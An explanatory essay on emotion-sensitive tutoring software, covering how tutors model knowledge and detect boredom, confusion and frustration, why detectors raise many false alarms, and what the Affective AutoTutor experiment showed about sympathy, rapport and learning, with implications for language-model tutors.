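# What emotion-sensitive tutoring systems teach about rapport in language models

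## What an affect-aware tutor is and how its effects are measured

An affect-aware tutor is teaching software that estimates how a learner feels during a lesson and changes its behaviour in response. Affect is the psychological term for feelings, and in this field it mostly means boredom, confusion, frustration and engagement. If a student working through physics problems slumps and stops typing, the tutor might display encouragement, offer an easier problem or point the student back to the diagram. Researchers have built these tutors since the early 2000s, mostly by adding to intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of software that models what a learner knows and picks problems, hints and feedback accordingly.

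Now that chatbots express sympathy to anyone who complains, it matters more whether a tutor's responses to emotion help students learn. Older tutoring systems are useful evidence because their designers could often turn those responses off, keep the lesson the same and compare the results.

### The tutoring loop

VanLehn (2006), in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, describes tutoring systems as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task, such as an algebra word problem. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes towards the solution and gives feedback and hints. VanLehn reserves the name "intelligent tutoring system" for software that has an inner loop, and calls programs that only mark the final answer computer-aided instruction.

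Tutoring systems usually order their hints from weak to strong. In Andes, a physics tutor, a student stuck on a problem about an elevator first gets a reminder that the elevator is slowing down. The second hint gives the general rule that a slowing object accelerates opposite to its velocity, and the third applies the rule to this elevator. The last hint is to draw the acceleration vector straight up. A student who stops at the first hint does most of the thinking, but students can also click straight through to the last one and copy the answer. This is a form of what researchers call gaming the system.

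Both loops can draw on a student model, a running record of what the learner seems to know. *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (Corbett, 2002) describes one way to keep this record, called knowledge tracing. The designers break the subject into small rules, such as "to solve X + a = b, subtract a from both sides", and the program stores a probability that the student has learned each one. Whenever a step requires a rule, the program first revises that probability based on whether the student got the step right, then adjusts it for the chance that the student has just learned the rule. If the revised probability is p and the chance of learning at each opportunity is t, the new estimate is p + (1 − p)t. With p at 0.60 and t at 0.20, the estimate rises to 0.68. The program keeps choosing problems that use the weak rules until every rule in the section reaches a threshold, typically 0.95.

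In a small test of this method with a programming tutor, Corbett reports that twelve students who worked until they reached mastery averaged 85 percent on a later test, against 68 percent for ten students who did a fixed set of 30 problems. The mastery group also did 40 percent more problems, so some of the advantage may come from extra practice. The procedure does not take the student's feelings into account.

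### The affect loop

An affect-aware tutor adds a second cycle, in which the software estimates what the student is feeling, responds, and uses what the student does next as evidence for its next estimate. D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues (2008) built this cycle into AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. Their version analysed the student's replies, posture and face for signs of boredom, engagement, confusion or frustration. It chose its next move based on both the feeling and the student's grasp of the material, and an animated character delivered that move with a matching expression and tone of voice.

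The two cycles can conflict, and in the 1990s del Soldato and du Boulay worked out what a program should do when that happens, in *Formalisation and implementation of motivational tactics in tutoring systems*. Their planner infers effort and confidence from behaviour. For example, it treats a request for help before any attempt at the problem as a sign of low confidence. When a student solves a problem after a long struggle but still has little confidence, a planner that considers only content moves on to something harder. The motivational planner picks a similar problem, so that the student can succeed again, and adds a comment linking the success to the effort. When a confident student solves a problem with almost no effort, it jumps to a much harder one, on the theory that easy success is boring.

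Researchers took the idea of an affect-aware tutor from watching people teach. Lepper and colleagues (1993), in *Motivational techniques of expert human tutors*, described how expert tutors bolster confidence, keep up a sense of challenge and provoke curiosity, which computer tutors of the time rarely did. At the MIT Media Lab, Kort, Reilly and Picard, in *An Affective Model of Interplay Between Emotions and Learning*, observed that teachers usually present polished material and leave out the mistakes, so students take their confusion as proof that they are stupid. The "Learning Companion" they planned in 2001 was meant to help learners carry on after a setback, not to keep them cheerful all the time. Picard, Papert and colleagues (2004), in *Affective Learning*, complained that using the computer as a model of the mind had led theorists to treat thinking as information processing and to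 neglect feeling.

Art Graesser, one of AutoTutor's developers, joined Kort and Picard on the 2008 version. James Lester and colleagues tried empathetic characters in an educational game called Crystal Island. Lester also co-wrote *Learner Characteristics and Feedback in Tutorial Dialogue* (Boyer, Phillips and colleagues, 2008), which treated tutoring as a trade-off between cognitive and motivational aims. The field has stayed small. *Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Fernández-Herrero, 2024) searched five years of publications and found 30 studies of 27 systems, most of which had never been used outside research.

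The argument from human tutors is weaker than it looks. VanLehn, in *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, agrees that tutors make motivational comments but finds their effect on learning unclear. VanLehn also concludes that human tutors and one class of tutoring systems are about equally effective. If software that ignores feelings can match people who attend to them, either the attention adds little or it adds something the tests don't measure. *I Feel Your Pain* (D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, 2014) is more hopeful, suggesting that tutoring systems had stopped improving perhaps partly because they neglected affect. Observing human tutors cannot settle the question, which requires experiments that add the affect loop to a working tutor.

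### Four kinds of response

D'Mello and colleagues classify what such a tutor can do using psychologist James Gross's modal model of emotion. In this model, a feeling arises when a person meets a situation, pays attention to it and judges what it means. A tutor can intervene at any of these points, or after the feeling has arisen. Gross lists five strategies. The first two, selecting a situation and modifying one, both amount to changing the task in a lesson.

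| What the tutor changes | Strategy in the modal model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Situation selection or modification | A spoken physics tutor, UNC-ITSPOKE, adds an explanatory dialogue when a student answers correctly but sounds unsure |
| The learner's attention | Attentional deployment | GazeTutor tracks the eyes and displays a reminder when the student looks away from the lesson |
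| How the learner interprets events | Cognitive change | Affective AutoTutor attributes confusion to difficult material, so that students need not blame themselves |
| How feelings are expressed | Response modulation | An animated companion mirrors the learner's posture and facial expression |

The last row fits Gross's description only loosely, because he was describing people who manage their own expression, for example by hiding annoyance. A sympathetic face on the screen instead changes the program's display. D'Mello and colleagues still count it as response modulation because emotional expressions tend to spread from one party to another.

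A change of task often brings task support, meaning hints, explanations or other help with the material. Affective support, such as a sympathetic sentence, addresses only how the learner feels. If a tutor responds to uncertainty with an extra explanation and scores go up, the explanation alone may have caused the gain. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman, who developed UNC-ITSPOKE, controlled for this by giving one comparison group the same kind of extra dialogue at random moments.

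A tutor can identify a student's feeling correctly and still respond in the wrong way. Boredom, for example, may come from work that seems pointless or is far too hard. D'Mello and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling less competent students how relevant mathematics was to their lives made them value it less, apparently because they found the message threatening.

Affective support is also a common way to build rapport. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) defines rapport as a combination of mutual attention, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination, the sense of being in step with the other party. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) still uses this definition for people and robots. As two people get to know each other, friendliness matters less and coordination matters more. Rapport on this account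 is a property of the pair, not a personality trait. Yet Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal allow that one person can make the other feel rapport by feigning interest and warmth. Coordination is harder to feign because it depends on being able to take the other's point of view.

With software, "rapport" often has to mean the learner's sense of rapport, which researchers usually measure by asking the learner. A rapport tactic is anything the software does to build or use that sense, such as expressing sympathy, giving praise, being polite or making small talk.

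### Measuring what the tutor did

The usual measure of learning is the gain from a test before the lesson to a test after it. Raw gain is the difference, post − pre. Normalized gain divides that difference by the room the student had for improvement:

(post − pre) / (maximum − pre)

Suppose the test has 20 points. A student who goes from 8 to 14 has a raw gain of 6 and a normalized gain of 6/12, or 0.5. A student who goes from 14 to 17 gains only 3 points but has the same normalized gain, 3/6. The measure is misleading near the top of the scale, where a student who slips from 19 to 18 has a normalized gain of −1.

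Researchers often compare two versions of a tutor using the standardized difference d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If students with the affect-aware version of our imaginary lesson gain 6 points on average and students with the plain version gain 5, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups, then d = (6 − 5)/4 = 0.25. If the gains follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group does better than about 60 percent of the second group.

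Corbett put the benefit of a cognitive tutor's step-by-step help at about one standard deviation over conventional instruction, so an affect loop has to improve on software that already teaches well. We also cannot assume that kindness helps. VanLehn cites a meta-analysis of hundreds of feedback experiments, by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, in which praise slightly harmed performance, with an effect of −0.17.

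Small groups make d unreliable. Winslow Burleson and Rosalind Picard tested a mirroring companion on 61 children in four conditions and found no significant overall differences. They then reported effects for girls, which are based on groups of seven or eight.

Besides learning, these experiments record what students felt or said, usually through questionnaires, and how they behaved, including persistence, requests for help and time on task. These outcomes often don't rise and fall together. D'Mello and colleagues review an experiment that gave 80 students motivational messages based on their inferred feelings. The students preferred the version with these messages but learned no more from it. GazeTutor's 48 students scored higher on questions that required deep reasoning, but their reported motivation and engagement did not change. Fernández-Herrero describes a system, tried with 85 students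 aged 6 to 18, that encouraged engagement and reduced boredom but had no significant effect on academic performance.

Students' reports of their own understanding are also an unreliable measure of learning. VanLehn recounts a study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which the students who learned little made positive comments about their understanding 85 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who learned a lot. The better students were quicker to notice what they had not understood.

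Persistence is ambiguous in another way, because a student may stay with a program out of interest in the problem, for the company of the on-screen character, or because clicking through hints is an easy way to finish. Even correct answers inside the tutor can overstate what a student has learned. Corbett found that knowledge tracing overestimated later test scores by about 10 percent because some students had picked up shallow rules that worked only in the tutor.

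### What a language model changes

A tutor that runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, differs from this design in several ways. One is that it responds to whatever the student types, including a question about the moon or a complaint about the teacher. VanLehn notes that students could ask a typical older system for help with a step, but could not ask other questions or steer it away from the problem.

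A language model also expresses sympathy fluently, composing each reply to fit the student's words, usually without anyone reviewing it first. Affective AutoTutor used short phrases that its designers had written in advance, so they could inspect every one. A language model also has no separate estimate of the student's mood and no table of the rules the student has mastered, unless a developer adds them. Because the same process produces both explanation and comfort, it is harder to remove the comfort and test what remains.

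Some of these products also keep a memory of earlier sessions. In Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's account, familiarity improves coordination, so memory could strengthen a student's sense of rapport, but it may not improve the teaching. In a study that VanLehn cites, human tutors who worked with the same student for an extended period were no more effective than when they rotated among students they hardly knew.

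Students used the older tutors only during lessons, in a laboratory or classroom, often with a teacher in the room. A chatbot that explains quadratic equations in the afternoon is still available at midnight, when the same student wants to talk about a quarrel with a friend. Any attachment the student formed during the lessons carries over into that conversation, which has no test before or after it to measure its effects.

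## Which emotions affect learning and how a tutor detects them

Designers of an emotion-sensitive tutor must decide which feelings are worth changing before they decide how the software should respond. In classrooms, boredom has turned out to be a more worrying sign than frustration, which research on computer users once concentrated on. Still, boredom's link to lower test scores is weaker than many researchers assumed. Current methods of detecting either feeling also make enough mistakes to limit what a tutor can sensibly do.

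### Boredom and frustration in three programs

Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010), in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, studied students using three programs. Twenty-eight American undergraduates spent 32 minutes learning about computers with AutoTutor. Thirty-six Filipino high-school students played The Incredible Machine, a game of mechanical puzzles, for ten minutes, and another 140 did algebra for 45 minutes in a tutor called Aplusix. The undergraduates watched a video of their own session afterwards and labelled their feelings every 20 seconds. Trained observers in the room labelled the feelings of the two high-school groups.

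Across all 204 students, engagement took up 60 percent of the time, confusion 13 percent, and boredom and frustration only 4 to 6 percent each. The large Aplusix group dominates these averages.

To find out which feelings last, the researchers used a measure called L. It compares the probability of a feeling, given what the student felt at the previous observation, with the overall probability of that feeling:

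L = (P(next | previous) − P(next)) / (1 − P(next))

L is 0 if the previous feeling makes no difference and 1 if the next feeling always follows it. Suppose a student is bored in 5 percent of all observations, but in 25 percent of those right after a bored one. Then L = (0.25 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 0.21. That is about the average for boredom in Aplusix, where an observer returned to the same student after three minutes. Boredom was more persistent than frustration or any other feeling in all three programs, though the puzzle game result comes from eight students and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

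Boredom also preceded bad behaviour in Aplusix, where students were more likely than usual to game the system at the observation after one in which they were bored (L = 0.13). None of the 39 students who became frustrated and none of the 121 who became confused gamed the system at the next observation. In the puzzle game, boredom had no significant effect overall, but three students who were bored more than a third of the time gamed the system in 26 percent of the observations that followed boredom, and the other five bored students never did. Baker and colleagues concluded that tutors should concentrate on boredom and that frustration often needs no remedy.

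The study behind that advice tracked feelings and behaviour. The link to learning comes from other research, in which students who gamed the system learned less. Boredom may not cause the gaming. An exercise that is far too easy could cause both, and cheering the student up would not fix the exercise. An earlier questionnaire study found more gaming among students who reported frustration. The two results are compatible, because an observer who returns after three minutes can miss a frustrated student who clicked through the hints and went back to work before then.

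### The path from confusion to boredom

The best-known account of how these feelings follow one another is Sidney D'Mello and Art Graesser's *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning* (2012). In their model, an engaged student becomes confused after reaching an impasse, such as a result that contradicts what the student expected. A student who resolves the confusion returns to engagement with a better understanding. A student who cannot resolve it gets stuck and frustrated, and if the frustration lasts, gives up and becomes bored. The other two of the model's six transitions, from frustration back to confusion and from boredom to frustration, are less fully explained.

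If confusion tends to turn into frustration and then boredom, tutoring software should step in while the student is still confused.

The sequence has proved hard to find in data. In 2018, Karumbaiah, Andres and colleagues looked for it in 24,330 observations of 180 Filipino students playing a physics game (*The Implications of a Subtle Difference in the Calculation of Affect Dynamics*). Researchers disagree about whether to count a student who stays confused as having moved from confusion to confusion, so the team analysed the data both ways. When they included repeats, two of the six predicted transitions were more likely than chance, confusion to frustration and frustration to boredom. Removing repeats left two different transitions above chance, engagement to confusion and confusion to engagement.

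Removing repeats also changes what counts as chance, as Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, in *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, showed afterwards. Suppose a study records four feelings and students switch between them at random. Each feeling makes up a quarter of the record. But once the analyst has deleted the repeats, a confused student can only move to one of the other three, so each of those follows confusion a third of the time. The formula then gives

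L = (1/3 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 1/9, or about 0.11

With n feelings, the chance value of L is 1/(n − 1)², but many researchers had kept testing their results against zero. In the first of their own two experiments, D'Mello and Graesser reported that the transition from confusion to frustration, with an L of 0.06, was significantly more likely than chance, but it was less likely than chance when measured against the correct value of 0.11. The same correction reverses six of the other ten significant transitions in the two experiments.

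Karumbaiah and colleagues then applied the corrected method to twelve data sets from about 2,100 learners, including primary-school classes, algebra students and army cadets training in battlefield medicine. When they combined the results, only the step from engagement to confusion was more likely than chance. Confusion led to frustration less often than chance would predict, and they found no clear sign that frustration led to boredom. The American data also supported a return from confusion to engagement. In the Philippine data, none of the six steps was more likely than chance.

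These results do not rule out that some students move from confusion through frustration to boredom. D'Mello and Graesser's undergraduates labelled their feelings at short intervals in a laboratory, whereas most of the re-analysed data came from observers who often returned to the same student only after a minute or more. These observers could have missed a quick sequence between visits. Still, a designer cannot assume that a confused student will go on to give up, so the model is a poor reason to intervene as soon as a student looks confused.

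### Feelings and test scores

Another way to choose which emotions to target is to ask which ones go with better or worse results. To check whether researchers were right to sort emotions into good and bad, Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues (2022) screened 1,861 papers for *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?* They kept 39 that compared specific emotions with an outcome measured outside the software, such as a test, a course grade or later college enrolment.

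*Beyond cold technology* (Loderer, Pekrun and Lester, 2020) averaged correlations from studies of emotion in learning with technology. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The table shows both sets of results. "Mixed" covers papers whose findings varied with the outcome, the version of the software or the method of analysis.

| Feeling | Papers in the review by Karumbaiah and colleagues | Positive | No significant link | Negative | Mixed | Average correlation with learning in Loderer and colleagues |
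|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 26 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0.18 (for enjoyment) |
| Confusion | 20 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | −0.09 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 4 | −0.07 (combined with anger) |
| Boredom | 22 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | −0.08 |

Only engagement fits the simple scheme, since no paper found that it went with worse results. Boredom tends to go with worse results, but its average correlation is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The averages for confusion and frustration come from only seven and six studies, and their margins of error are wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Frustration is also hard to study because it is rare, and a small sample can easily miss a real effect.

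The evidence on confusion is the least settled. Seven of the eight papers with any negative result for it were based on classroom studies. The laboratory studies mostly gave undergraduates or graduate students a short lesson and tested them straight afterwards, whereas some classroom studies followed younger students for years. Confusion that a university student clears up in ten minutes may do no harm, while a twelve-year-old's confusion about fractions can last all term. One of the reviewed studies counted confusion as resolved if at least two 20-second clips without confusion followed, and as prolonged if it filled at least three clips in a row. Resolved confusion was associated with more learning and prolonged confusion with less. Some experimenters have confused students on purpose to make them think harder.

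How students respond to a feeling may matter more than the feeling itself. In *Emotions in Action*, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026) analysed 122 middle-school students playing Crystal Island, a game in which players investigate a disease outbreak. Lester's group had tried out empathetic characters in the same game. Bored students tended to wander around the island, and both boredom and wandering were associated with less learning and lower motivation. Confused or frustrated students varied much more. Those who organised their findings, looked something up or tested a hypothesis tended to learn more, while those who wandered aimlessly tended to have weaker knowledge and motivation.

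Zambrano and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same game in which confused students did better if they kept working on the science, while frustrated students seemed to do better if they took a break and explored. A tutor that mistook one emotion for the other would therefore give the wrong advice.

Some researchers doubt that confusion and frustration are separate feelings and speak of "confrustion". Students who felt more confrustion scored lower on later tests, but that correlation doesn't mean a tutor should always prevent it. Students also felt more confrustion when they studied worked examples that contained deliberate errors, and those examples improved their scores. Replacing them with more pleasant examples would have made the lesson less effective.

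Loderer and colleagues also found that enjoyment was related much more strongly to engagement and motivation (0.45) than to learning outcomes (0.18). A program could therefore greatly improve how students feel and behave but barely raise their test scores. Enjoyment was also closely related to students' beliefs that they can manage the work (0.50) and that it is worth doing (0.56). These figures come mainly from questionnaires, many of which asked students how they usually feel, so they cannot establish what causes what. If the beliefs do drive enjoyment, a task that students can manage and see the point of is likely to increase it more than a cheerful remark would.

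On this evidence, a tutor should attend first to boredom, then to confusion that goes on too long. Frustration is a lower priority than is often assumed, because it is rare, often passes, and sometimes accompanies useful work.

### Human observers

Most detectors of student emotion start with human labels. In the classroom method that Baker's group used, an observer stands diagonally behind or in front of a student and watches from the corner of the eye for 20 seconds, so that students can't tell who is being watched. The observer writes down the first feeling that shows and moves on to the next student. A written guide lists typical signs, such as slouching or resting the chin on a palm for boredom, and banging on the keyboard for frustration.

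Two observers watch the same student so that researchers can check whether they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one feeling dominates. If a class is engaged 73 percent of the time, two observers who handed out the label "engaged" at random at that rate would both write it for 53 percent of the clips. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

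kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Trained observers watching the same student at the same moment still disagree fairly often about what the student feels, though they agree more on what the student is doing. Baker and colleagues report this agreement as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In both school studies, kappa was 0.63 for feelings. For behaviour, such as chatting or gaming the system, it was 0.71 in one study and 0.78 in the other.

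Observers can agree perfectly about what a student feels and still be wrong. AutoTutor's developers asked college students to label their own feelings after a session, then asked two accomplished teachers to label the students' feelings too. The teachers' labels were not very reliable and did not match the students' own. This weakens part of the original case for affect-aware tutors, which was inspired by teachers who seem to read their students well. Good teachers may rely less on reading emotions than they appear to, or they may read them better in students they know.

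Students' own reports are also an unreliable standard. Students forget what they felt, and some do not want to admit it. Loderer and colleagues suggest that students may hide confusion because it seems to imply that they failed to understand. Asking students during the lesson avoids the memory problem but interrupts their work.

The method used to label emotions can change a study's conclusion. In the 2022 review by Karumbaiah and colleagues, 9 of 13 results for boredom were significant when software supplied the labels, compared with 6 of 12 when students labelled a recording of themselves. Software can label far more clips, which makes small effects easier to find, so the difference does not prove that the software's labels are better.

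### Cameras and posture sensors

A camera-based detector first locates points on the face, such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, and tracks how they move. It then summarises several seconds of movement as a set of numbers. A classifier, a program trained on clips that people have labelled, turns those numbers into a probability for each feeling. Pressure sensors in a chair give the same kind of program data on how the student leans and fidgets.

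González Esparza (2022), in *Automatically Detecting Affect in Computer-Based Learning Environments*, reviewed 36 studies and found that they used facial expressions more than any other physical signal to detect emotion. Two-thirds of the studies recruited university students, and few measured both feelings and achievement.

Facial expressions are less suited to detecting emotion in lessons than in other settings. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people express basic emotions such as anger and fear, but boredom and confusion may not have equally recognisable expressions. A student who frowns at an equation may be annoyed or just thinking hard. Sensors also work best in a controlled laboratory. In a classroom, students turn to talk to a friend or put a hand over their mouth, and the school has to pay for equipment at every desk. The European Union also bans software that infers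 students' emotions from biometric signals such as facial expressions, with narrow exceptions.

### Log data

Detectors that rely on log data avoid extra equipment. A log is the tutor's own record of clicks, typing, errors, pauses and requests for help. Morais, Goldoni and colleagues (2024), in *Sensor-free Affect Detection in Learning Environments*, describe how developers build such a detector:

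1. They record the log while observers or the students themselves label feelings, and match the two by time.
2. They turn the log into features, such as errors per minute or the average time between actions. One project calculated 92 features for each 20-second window.
3. They fit a model to the labelled windows, usually a separate one for each feeling. Because frustrated windows are scarce, they may duplicate some or discard many of the others so that the model does not simply ignore the rare feeling.
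4. They test the model on data that it has not been fitted to.

In a 2014 project that Morais and colleagues cite, agreement between the detector and human observers averaged a kappa of 0.354 across frustration, boredom, confusion and engagement. That is clearly better than chance but well below the 0.63 that Baker's observers reached with each other. A later detector ran live in a training simulation for combat medics and used its estimates to give trainees feedback.

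Newer detectors use deep learning, and for many feelings they approach or reach 0.8 on a different scale, AUC. For frustration, AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen frustrated clip a higher score than a randomly chosen clip without frustration. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on how rare frustration is, so a detector with a high AUC can still be wrong most of the times it reports frustration.

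A detector may also lose accuracy when developers use it in another program or with another group of students. A long pause in an algebra tutor might suggest that a student is stuck, but in a reading exercise it might mean only that the student is reading.

A more basic objection to using logs is that a detector may infer confusion mainly from repeated errors. In that case, the finding that confused students learn less is little more than a finding that students who make many errors learn less. A tutor could also respond to the errors directly, as ordinary intelligent tutoring systems already do. Detecting the emotion is useful only if it separates students who need different treatment, such as two students with the same number of errors, only one of whom is about to give up.

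### Speech, text and language models

Speech carries information that a log lacks. A hesitant "the acceleration is... downward?" and a brisk "downward" give the same correct answer, but only the first suggests that the student is guessing. UNC-ITSPOKE, the spoken physics tutor that adds an explanation when a student sounds unsure, builds on earlier work that combined the sound of the voice with features of the conversation. Speech is harder to record clearly in a room where thirty students are talking.

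Typed text preserves a student's words without the tone of voice. Older programs looked for patterns that their developers had chosen or extracted from labelled dialogues. A developer can instead give a language model a list of possible feelings, with definitions, and ask it to label the student's latest message based on the conversation so far. The developer can also include a few labelled examples or train the model further on a larger set. Models that accept sound and images can receive a recording or a video frame along with the text.

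A language model does not need a new set of hand-built features for every tutor, and it can use context that a list of keywords would miss. For example, "Great, another fraction" is probably a complaint, despite the cheerful word. But if the model receives only the student's messages, it has almost no evidence of emotion when a student stares at the screen for four minutes and then types "ok", while a log-based detector would at least record the pause.

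The wording of the instruction also affects the labels. If it offers only boredom, confusion and frustration, the model has to pick one even when the student is working happily. A developer can reduce this problem by allowing "engaged" and "cannot tell" as answers and checking how often the model uses them. In a real class, "engaged" should be by far the most common label.

Developers who test such a system face the same difficulty that arose with the AutoTutor teachers. If they compare the model's labels with those of people who read the same transcript, a high score shows only that the model's labels match an outsider's reading, not that the student felt that way. A better test would also compare the labels with what students reported at the time and give results for each feeling separately, because a model that labelled every message "engaged" would look accurate overall.

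A chatbot's sympathetic reply depends on a guess about the student's feelings, and nobody can check how often that guess is right unless it is recorded. A developer who has the chatbot label the student's emotion before replying, and stores the label, can at least count the mistakes.

### When most alarms are false

To see why these error rates matter, suppose a tutor divides its lessons into 1,000 short clips, and the student is frustrated in 100 of them. The detector flags 70 percent of the frustrated clips (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 80 percent of the others (its specificity).

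| | Student frustrated | Student not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| No alarm | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the detector's 250 alarms, or 28 percent, are correct. False alarms outnumber true ones because they can occur in nine times as many clips. Overall, the detector is right about 790 clips, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 900.

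This imaginary detector performs about as well as real ones. Its kappa is 0.30, close to the average of 0.354 in the 2014 project. If its scores follow bell curves, its AUC is about 0.83, slightly above what the better log-based detectors achieve.

The example also assumes more frustration than Karumbaiah and colleagues found in the twelve data sets they re-analysed, where it made up between 0 and 6 percent of observations. At 3 percent, the same detector would raise 215 alarms, of which 21, or about one in ten, would be right. Boredom is more common in those data, at 3 to 17 percent, but even at 17 percent, only 42 percent of the alarms from a detector of the same quality would be right.

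Developers can make the detector more cautious. In the original example, raising specificity from 80 to about 92 percent, with sensitivity unchanged, would make half of the alarms correct. Developers could also make the tutor wait for two alarms in a row before responding. If every feeling lasted through both clips and the errors were independent, 49 frustrated students and 36 others would trigger a response, so 58 percent of the responses would be justified. The gain would be smaller in practice, because frustration often passes before the second clip and a student who always types slowly may set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

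Suppose that each alarm triggers a message such as "I can see this is frustrating. Don't worry, you can do it." In the original example, 180 of the 250 messages go to students who are not frustrated. Most of them are probably concentrating. The message interrupts them and may suggest that the tutor expects them to struggle. After a few such messages, students may stop reading them, including the ones that apply. If each mistaken message does some harm, each correct one has to do about 2.6 times as much good (180/70) to offset it. The 30 frustrated students the detector missed get no message.

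A response that does little harm when the tutor's guess is wrong makes more sense. The tutor could highlight the hint button and let the student decide whether to use it, or wait until the end of the problem and ask how it went. Asking lets the student correct the guess, but asking too often would also disrupt the lesson.

A tutor's sympathy is more likely to be appropriate when the student brings up the feeling. Suppose students complain in 20 of the 100 frustrated clips and in only 9 of the 900 others. A tutor that offered sympathy only after a complaint would be right 20 times out of 29, or 69 percent. A language model is well suited to this because it can recognise a complaint however the student words it. But a tutor following this rule would offer no sympathy in the other 80 frustrated clips, and how much those students lose depends on whether sympathy helps them learn.

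## Sympathy and encouragement from the tutor

Affective AutoTutor's developers tested whether sympathy helps students learn by comparing the tutor with a version that gave the same lesson without sympathy. The sympathetic version helped students who knew little about the subject, but only in the second half-hour, and it did not help more knowledgeable students. Few other tutors have raised test scores with kind words alone, although students often liked the software and sometimes worked with it for longer.

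### One exchange with Affective AutoTutor

AutoTutor asks a difficult question, such as how a computer loads its operating system at startup, and helps the student put together an answer over dozens of turns. At each turn, the affective version first estimates what the student is feeling. Its detectors for conversation, face and posture each produce a probability for every feeling, and the program gives a detector more weight for the feelings it has identified well in the past. Related feelings then raise each other's scores and unrelated ones lower them, so signs of confusion also count a little towards frustration. The program acts on the feeling with the highest score. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser (2011), in *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor*, report that this procedure picks the right one of four states about half the time, so many of the sympathetic messages respond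 to a feeling the student does not have.

A set of rules then chooses the reply. The rules use the current feeling, the program's confidence in that estimate, the previous feeling, the student's ability so far and the quality of the latest answer. Imagine a student who has been doing well but has just given a poor answer. The program is fairly sure that the student is bored, and a moment ago it detected frustration. Its reply has three parts:

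1. Feedback on the answer, such as "That is not right", which the animated character delivers with a slight frown and a shake of the head. A good answer would have earned a big smile and a nod.
2. A sympathetic remark, drawn at random from a list written for this combination of circumstances. One of them begins "Maybe this topic is getting old" and offers to help the student finish and move on. The character's face changes to match, and its synthesized voice changes in pitch and speed.
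3. The next step of the lesson, such as a hint or a request for a missing word.

If the program detects no particular feeling, it uses a neutral phrase such as "Moving on" instead of the sympathetic remark. The next step of the lesson depends on what the student knows, not on what the student feels, so a bored student gets sympathy followed by the same hint that ordinary AutoTutor would have given. The comparison is clean because the two versions differ in affective support but not in task support.

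### Why the messages blame the material

Every sympathetic message attributes the student's difficulty to the lesson or the tutor. The tutor might tell a confused student that "some of this material can be confusing", or that its own explanations are not always clear. The developers took this rule partly from attribution theory, research by the psychologists Fritz Heider, Bernard Weiner and others into how people explain events, including their own successes and failures. A student who cannot answer a question and concludes "I'm bad at computers" expects to fail the next one too and has little reason to try it, but a student who concludes that the chapter is hard can try again without feeling stupid.

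The rule has drawbacks. Some students are confused because they skipped the reading, and the program gives them the same excuse as everyone else. Blaming the material also gives the student nothing to change. Other designers prefer growth-mindset messages, which draw on psychologist Carol Dweck's argument that children work harder when they believe intelligence can grow. These messages emphasize effort, which the student controls. But a student who has already worked hard and failed may take them as an accusation.

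### What 84 students learned

In the experiment, 84 students took a test on computer literacy and then spent 30 minutes on each of two topics with the same tutor, either the affective or the ordinary one. The questions on a final test required reasoning rather than recall. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser split the students into two groups at the middle of the range of first-test scores and compared normalized gains.

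The affective tutor made no reliable difference for the less knowledgeable students in the first session. In the second, those who used it learned more than those with the ordinary tutor, with a standardized difference of 0.713. They also did better on related topics that neither session had covered. The more knowledgeable students did not benefit in either session, and in the first they learned less with the affective tutor than with the ordinary one.

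The developers concluded that there is a "time for emoting". They argued that students do not need sympathy until they run into trouble, and that competent students would rather get on with the content. They suggested starting beginners with the plain tutor and switching on the sympathy once problems appear. No one in the experiment received that sequence, because each student used the same version for the whole hour.

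Art Graesser gave a somewhat different explanation to Education Week (2009), a newspaper for American schools. He said a tutor should not become emotional too quickly, because students "seem to need conventional action to build up some bonding". If sympathy helps because a student is struggling, it should help one who struggles in the first five minutes, but if it depends on familiarity, that student should have to wait. By the second session students had had time to struggle and to get used to the tutor, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters for chatbots because users are often frustrated in their first message, before any familiarity has developed.

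The experiment also did not test whether the sympathy has to match the student's feelings. That would have required a third group whose tutor delivered the same messages at random moments, like the comparison group in the UNC-ITSPOKE study of uncertain students. Since the detector was wrong about half the time, beginners may have benefited from a generally friendlier tutor rather than from one that recognised their frustration.

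### Liking a tutor and learning from it

Sidney D'Mello and Graesser later examined what the same students thought of the two tutors. Students' ratings of their enjoyment and of how much they had learned did not track their actual gains. But students who found the tutor more like a human tutor tended to learn more, and D'Mello and colleagues call this perception a powerful predictor of learning. It grew from the first session to the second, more so with the affective version.

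The influence could also run the other way, so this may not be a reason to make tutors more human. How human the tutor seemed to students was related to the quality of its feedback. AutoTutor evaluates an answer by comparing it with anticipated answers. When a student types only two of four expected key words, it may give lukewarm feedback on an answer that the student considers complete. Students who give fuller answers get more sensible replies, so they may both learn more and find the tutor more human.

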